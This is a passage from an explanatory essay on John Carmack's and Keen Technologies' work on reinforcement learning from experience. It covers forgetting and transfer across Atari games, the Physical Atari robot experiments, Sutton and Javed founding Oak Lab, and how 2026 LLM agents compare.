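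This is a good argument for continued contact with the world, but it doesn't apply directly to pretraining. In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the text that comes next in its data, so its targets don't depend on its own predictions. Carmack's warning does apply to the rehearsal he suggests to counter forgetting.

### Transferring skill to a new game

An agent with a perfect memory could still be a poor learner. Carmack complains that even the best agents play a new game "like an idiot". He finds that understandable in an infant, but thinks an agent that has spent weeks mastering dozens of games should learn the next one much faster.

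Carmack cites a past contest as evidence. OpenAI's Gotta Learn Fast challenge asked for agents that could use earlier experience of Sonic the Hedgehog on new levels. He says the winners learned from scratch because the allowance of a million steps was big enough to do so. The result therefore reflects the contest's generous allowance more than whether transfer is possible.

DeepMind's 2022 model Gato is stronger evidence. Carmack reports that after training on other games, Gato learned a new game less well than a network starting from scratch, an effect called negative transfer. "It is a challenge to just not get worse!" he writes. But Gato had learned by imitating recordings of other agents, so the result does not show what happens to an agent that learns from its own experience. It is also a single result from a model more than four years old.

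Part of the trouble is that networks lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, as training goes on. BBF, an agent that learns Atari games from about two hours of play, does much better because its training program periodically resets parts of its network. Carmack takes this as a clear sign that "something fundamental is not right". He suspects that plasticity conflicts with generalisation, because an agent generalises by ignoring details but has to notice details that don't mean anything yet to learn something new. He admits nobody has a strong theory of either. An agent may have to learn its first games more slowly to learn later ones quickly.

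### Exploring when rewards are rare

Most Atari games award points every few seconds, which makes them easier for RL than ordinary work. Carmack wants an economically valuable agent to carry out long sequences of actions with a reward only at the end. Any game can test this if the agent receives its total score only when the game is over. A full game of Pitfall! lasts 20 minutes, or 72,000 frames. An agent that acts every fourth frame would make 18,000 decisions before receiving a single score.

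Agents commonly explore by picking a random action now and then. In Carmack's tests, agents that followed their best guess 90% of the time scored much worse than agents that did so 99% of the time. At 15 decisions a second, the 90% agents make a random move about every two-thirds of a second, compared with about every seven seconds for the 99% agents. In Q*bert, the player is at the edge of the board half the time and can lose a life with one wrong move. Random moves are also a hopeless way to search the billions of combinations on a modern game controller.

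Carmack is interested in artificial curiosity, an internal reward for finding something new. He extends the idea to choosing which game to play. People left in a room full of Atari games would play one for a while, get bored or frustrated and move to another. An agent might do the same if it earned a reward for each new entry in its own top ten scores, with smaller rewards for games it had already mastered. He also asks whether agents can "rage quit". These are ideas for experiments, and he says it isn't clear that researchers are on the right track with the hardest exploration games.

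### A benchmark that comes back to old games

Carmack proposes a benchmark in which an agent plays a set of games one after another, then repeats the set. Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for the talk, gives tentative figures of eight games, three cycles and 400,000 frames per cycle. The last figure appears to mean 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours of play, for each game in each cycle. That would make 24 sessions, which fits the slides' estimate that the total computation would be close to that of Atari 100k, an existing test that allows the same amount of play on each of 26 games.

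The final score is the sum of the agent's scores in the last cycle only. The agent has the full set of joystick actions, and the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so memorising an exact sequence does not work. Carmack left open whether to add a control delay or run the games in real time. To be useful at all, an agent must at least score higher than BBF does when it learns each game from scratch.

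The scores below are invented. Zero stands for random play and 100 for a skilled person.

| Agent | Game 1, end of first session | Game 1, start of second session | Game 8, average over first session | Total for last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from scratch every session | 60 | 0 | 30 | 240 |
| Forgets but transfers | 60 | 5 | 45 | 360 |
| Remembers but does not transfer | 60 | 55 | 30 | 520 |
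| Remembers and transfers | 60 | 55 | 45 | 600 |

Forgetting shows up as a drop between the second and third columns. The agent that forgets falls from 60 to 5 while playing the other seven games. Failed transfer shows up in the first session of game 8, where the agent that remembers everything averages 30, the same as if it had never played the other seven. An average below 30 would mean negative transfer.

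The table also shows that memory alone could produce a high score, although Carmack wanted the total to reward speed of learning, memory and transfer together. In the last column, the agent that cannot transfer at all still scores more than double the baseline, because by then it has had three sessions at every game and the baseline agent has had one. Adding a ninth game that the agent plays only at the end would measure transfer more cleanly.

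### Could pretraining solve exploration?

Patel's point that RL needs some early successes applies especially to games with rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key. A person who sees the key guesses that it opens a door, but an RL agent trained from scratch has to reach the key by chance before it can learn that keys are useful. An LLM's training text covers keys, doors and skulls, and very probably this game, so the LLM can make sensible guesses from the start.

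Carmack doesn't really answer this objection in his notes. His abandoned plan to start with television rested on the same idea, that knowledge acquired passively makes it easier to learn by acting, and he postponed the plan without showing that it fails. He reports that he twice replaced his simple image-processing network with a large one designed to classify photographs, and that his agents then played worse. This suggests that a network designed for one task may not suit another, but it is weak evidence about whether knowledge transfers. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 have strengthened the objection since he spoke, because that model started from pretraining and explored unfamiliar environments successfully.

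### Does real time rule out computation?

Real-time action is also hard to reconcile with the Bitter Lesson, which favours methods that can use ever more computation. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second has 67 milliseconds for each. It can't search through millions of possibilities or write out a long chain of reasoning in that time, and if it stopped to think for a minute, it would miss 900 decisions.

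Carmack comes closest to answering this in the slides, where Keen Technologies says that human-level play looks feasible, "especially if talking to a remote big GPU". A larger chip would compute more in 67 milliseconds, and the limit will ease as chips improve. Learning also doesn't have to meet the same deadline as acting. Carmack suggests running the two in parallel on the GPU, so an agent could act quickly on habits it learns more slowly in the background.

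More computation cannot speed up the world, though, so a single agent sees about five million frames a day however powerful its computer is. Carmack can answer this objection because he treats the single stream as a test of the algorithm rather than the way to build the finished system. He expects agents to learn much faster from many environments at once, and says this will be important for training an AGI.

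Carmack says less about tasks that don't change while the agent thinks, such as mathematical proofs and most computer code. An LLM can spend hours of computation on one step of such a task, and in the notes Carmack gives no reason why it would do better if it had first learned to act in real time.

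## Robot experiments, Sutton's departure and the progress of LLM agents, 2026

Keen built its Atari-playing robot to study learning in a world that keeps moving while the agent decides. The early version that Carmack showed in his 2025 talk played a real console, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a finished design that other researchers can copy and reports what agents learned on it. Its five authors include Carmack, Sutton and Khurram Javed, the first author and a former student of Sutton's.

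### A robot that plays Atari

A small box shows an Atari game on a 5-inch screen at 60 frames a second. A camera films the screen, and a desktop computer runs the learning program. Three servo motors work the stick and fire button of an ordinary Atari joystick plugged into the box. Javed and colleagues put the cost at under $1,000. A consumer 3D printer can make the robot's custom parts in about 12 hours.

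The agent gets everything through the camera, including its reward. Square markers at the corners of the screen let the software find the picture. Two more markers beside the game signal the reward. One shows whether it is 1, 0 or −1, and the other changes with every new reward, so that two in quick succession are counted separately. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out from the picture what counts as success, which a person playing an unfamiliar game would have to do.

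In 2022 Carmack told Fridman that an AI did not need a body, because physical machinery breaks and slows everything down. On Keen's robot, screws worked loose, plastic gears wore out and a plastic fitting snapped. Once the team had fixed these faults, the robot began to wear out the joystick because its movements were too jerky. The team smoothed the movements, but then a stuck motor could draw so much current that somebody had to restart it by hand. They solved this with a software reflex that stops the movement and cuts the motor's torque for a millisecond whenever the current passes 1,200 milliamps. After that the robots ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

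The team measured the robot's reaction time by displaying markers that each stood for a joystick movement and timing its response. The robot took about 165 milliseconds, close to a person's reaction time, or roughly ten frames of the game. A neural network needs additional time to choose an action.

The agent picks a new action 15 times a second, so at any moment it has not yet seen the effects of its last two or three actions. It sends each action immediately, then learns before the next camera image arrives. Along with the image, the network receives a running summary of the agent's recent actions, which probably helps it allow for movements already under way. Nobody tells it how long the delay is, which fits Carmack's view that a general agent should learn this for itself.

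The agent estimates the value of its choices and corrects each estimate towards

$$G_t=\sum_{k=1}^{12}0.99^{\,k-1}\,r_{t+k}+0.99^{12}\,\hat{Q}_{t+12}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each camera frame and $\hat{Q}_{t+12}$ is the network's own estimate of the value of its situation 12 frames later. The camera takes 30 frames a second, so 12 frames cover 0.4 seconds, long enough for most actions to have had some effect on the screen. The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count for less, and a reward ten seconds away counts for only about 5%. The agents therefore learned to collect points that come fairly quickly. With these settings they would have almost no reason to care about a single reward at the end of a 20-minute game, which is the kind of task Carmack wants agents to master.

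For each correction, the agent uses 16 moments of play: the four most recent and twelve it picks at random from those it has stored. This is closer to Carmack's view that an agent may replay stored experience than to Sutton's ideal of learning from each moment without storing it.

The agents learned all six games the team tried: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted five and a half hours, or about 1.2 million frames of play, which is less than 1% of the 200 million frames that researchers usually allow in simulation. The team repeated every game four or five times with the same settings, for a total of about 145 hours, and nobody had to step in.

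Javed and colleagues measured the average reward since the start of each run, including early poor play, instead of final game scores. This average suits an agent that is supposed to learn for as long as it runs, but it doesn't show how well the agents played compared with people.

### The same game on another robot

The team also let agents learn for six hours and saved what they had learned. The team then tested each agent without further learning, once on the robot used for learning and once on a second robot of the same design with its own joystick. The agents did worse on the unfamiliar robot in all six games, especially those that need precise timing.

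In Pong, the player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. On the unfamiliar robot, the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. It seems to have learned both the game and the exact timing of one arm and joystick. If another joystick responds even a frame or two later, the paddle stops in the wrong place although the plan was right. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system learned in and those it is used in. It occurred even though the team had tried to make the robots identical.

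In two games, the team let the agents keep learning after the move, and the agents played better. Javed and colleagues take this as evidence that robots need to adapt on the device. The result supports Carmack's practical point that a frozen policy can fail for reasons its developers never thought of.

 

But the experiment doesn't show that the weights have to change. A player who sees the ball pass just under the paddle can aim lower next time, and a network with a memory of recent misses might do the same in context. Developers could also train one policy on many slightly different robots so that it learns to adjust for their differences. Javed and colleagues tried neither, though they suggest comparing direct learning with training in simulation and training on human data.

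Some of the improvement after the move may also have come from ordinary practice, since the agents had trained for only six hours. The paper doesn't describe moving agents in the opposite direction to check whether the second robot was simply harder to play on, or returning them to their first robot to see whether they had forgotten it.

The team did not test an LLM or any other pretrained model. Each agent started from scratch and learned a single game, so the experiments don't address Carmack's questions about learning games in sequence and using skills from earlier games in new ones.

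### Sutton and Javed found Oak Lab

On 13 July 2026, Sutton announced that he and Javed were leaving Keen to start a company called Oak Lab. He said they had "broken away" to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They were two of the six researchers Keen had listed in the slides for Carmack's 2025 talk.

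Sutton praised Carmack and Keen in the announcement, and there is no evidence of a quarrel. He gave a scientific reason for leaving. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas to support AI's more ambitious goals. Carmack had sounded more hopeful about the existing tools in early 2023, when he said they would almost certainly lead to AGI once somebody worked out how to combine them, but it would be a guess to say this difference caused the split.

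Oak Lab's website describes a focus on learning from experience instead of large data sets, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Sutton and Javed explained this focus in their interview with Sequoia Capital, starting from the "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent can therefore never know everything in advance and has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

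They don't think developers can get around this with synthetic data, which a computer generates to supplement human data. Javed's example is a drone that steers by echolocation, like a bat. Someone would have to understand the problem to generate the right data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need that expertise. The interviewers objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers have to keep correcting those simulators against the real world, and that an agent should learn and correct its own model. The Pong result is a small example of his point, since even a second copy of the robot didn't match the first closely enough to stand in for it.

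Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is a separate step size $\alpha_i$ for each weight, as in the Alberta Plan. For a simple network with features $x_i$, a surprise of size $\delta$ on a new screen $s'$ then changes the estimated value of an old screen $s$ by

$$\Delta V(s)=\delta\sum_i \alpha_i\,x_i(s)\,x_i(s')$$

If the weights behind an old skill have tiny step sizes, the sum stays small and the skill survives. But those weights can hardly learn anything new, so the network needs a supply of fresh ones. Sutton and colleagues published an algorithm for this, continual backprop, in Nature. It works like ordinary training, except that it keeps adding units with new random weights, and training then determines which are useful.

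Sutton hopes to make the two parts work well together in the next couple of years, so the solution is still a research plan. Javed thinks it could help LLMs too. However, developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge.

This disagreement with LLM builders is narrower than Sutton's 2025 remarks to Patel suggested. Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they want, as long as the model keeps learning while in use. Sutton calls LLMs "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, and estimates that language use is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gives no calculation, so the figure is best read as a way of saying that most of the work remains.

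Their long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need only 20. That calculation supports the ten-year estimate, but five years would bring only a tenfold improvement.

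Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, and he thinks this keeps large laboratories with products to sell from trying the approach. He may be right about the laboratories, but his prediction means that outsiders could learn little from weak early results at Oak Lab about whether the idea is sound.

### What LLM agents achieved

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. Carmack's 2022 standard would not settle the matter either, because he wanted a being that most people would recognise as intelligent,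 conscious and more or less on a human level.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar environments, are more informative. It scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether the software preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

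Carmack's 2025 complaint that the best agents play a new game "like an idiot" no longer holds for agents in general. Each Physical Atari agent made about 300,000 choices to learn one game, while Astra mastered most of its ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer moves than people need. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because only Atari requires quick reactions. But Astra's pretraining clearly gave it a large advantage over an agent that starts from nothing.

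Astra was less reliable on some other tests. AGI Society lists its scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

According to The Decoder, Sutton had argued in June that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own output, and so cannot make real discoveries. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Astra then formalised and verified the proof. The result is hard to reconcile with Sutton's conclusion. He has a partial defence, because in the Sequoia interview he sets mathematics apart as a field whose rules are known, so an agent does not have to learn them from experience. Still, a proof checker only checks whether steps are valid, and the model presumably had to judge which approaches were worth pursuing.

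### The joystick challenge

In 2025, Carmack challenged the makers of dancing humanoid robots to have a robot pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game. Developers can perfect a dance in advance, so the robot need not learn anything during the performance. Preparing a robot for a game they did not expect would be much harder.

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning an unfamiliar game, but not control of a body. A humanoid would also have to grip and move the joystick, and the Pong result suggests that small differences in how a joystick responds would matter.

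Speed would also be a difficulty. A model can take its time over each move in ARC-AGI-3, but the ball in Pong keeps moving while the player thinks. An LLM agent might solve this by writing a small, fast program and training it to play. Carmack could fairly object that the program, rather than the agent, had learned the game, though that might not matter to someone who only wanted the game played.

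ARC-AGI-3's largest omission is that it doesn't test whether experience changes a system lastingly. Astra's scores don't show whether the model would still have its new skill a month later without a record of what happened. Keen's agents store their skill in their weights, but each has learned only one game, and their robot can only work a joystick.

Some companies already change an LLM's weights after release. Javed's example is Tab, the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor. As he understands it, the company collects data from many users and then updates the model in one large batch. He considers this inefficient for someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific. It also depends on having many users, because their varied work protects the model's older knowledge, much as shuffled data do in pretraining. A robot learning a game by itself lacks this protection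 because it learns only from its own experience.

Carmack made his case for learning from experience in May 2025, sixteen months before Astra's results. A month earlier, he had defended AI tools for programmers, predicting in a post that Willison quotes that the world would be "vastly wealthier" in the content available at any given cost. Better coding agents are therefore consistent with his earlier views. Astra's quick learning in unfamiliar environments is more awkward for his approach. Keen was still training agents from scratch in the Physical Atari paper of June 2026, but that paper came out before Astra and does not discuss language models.
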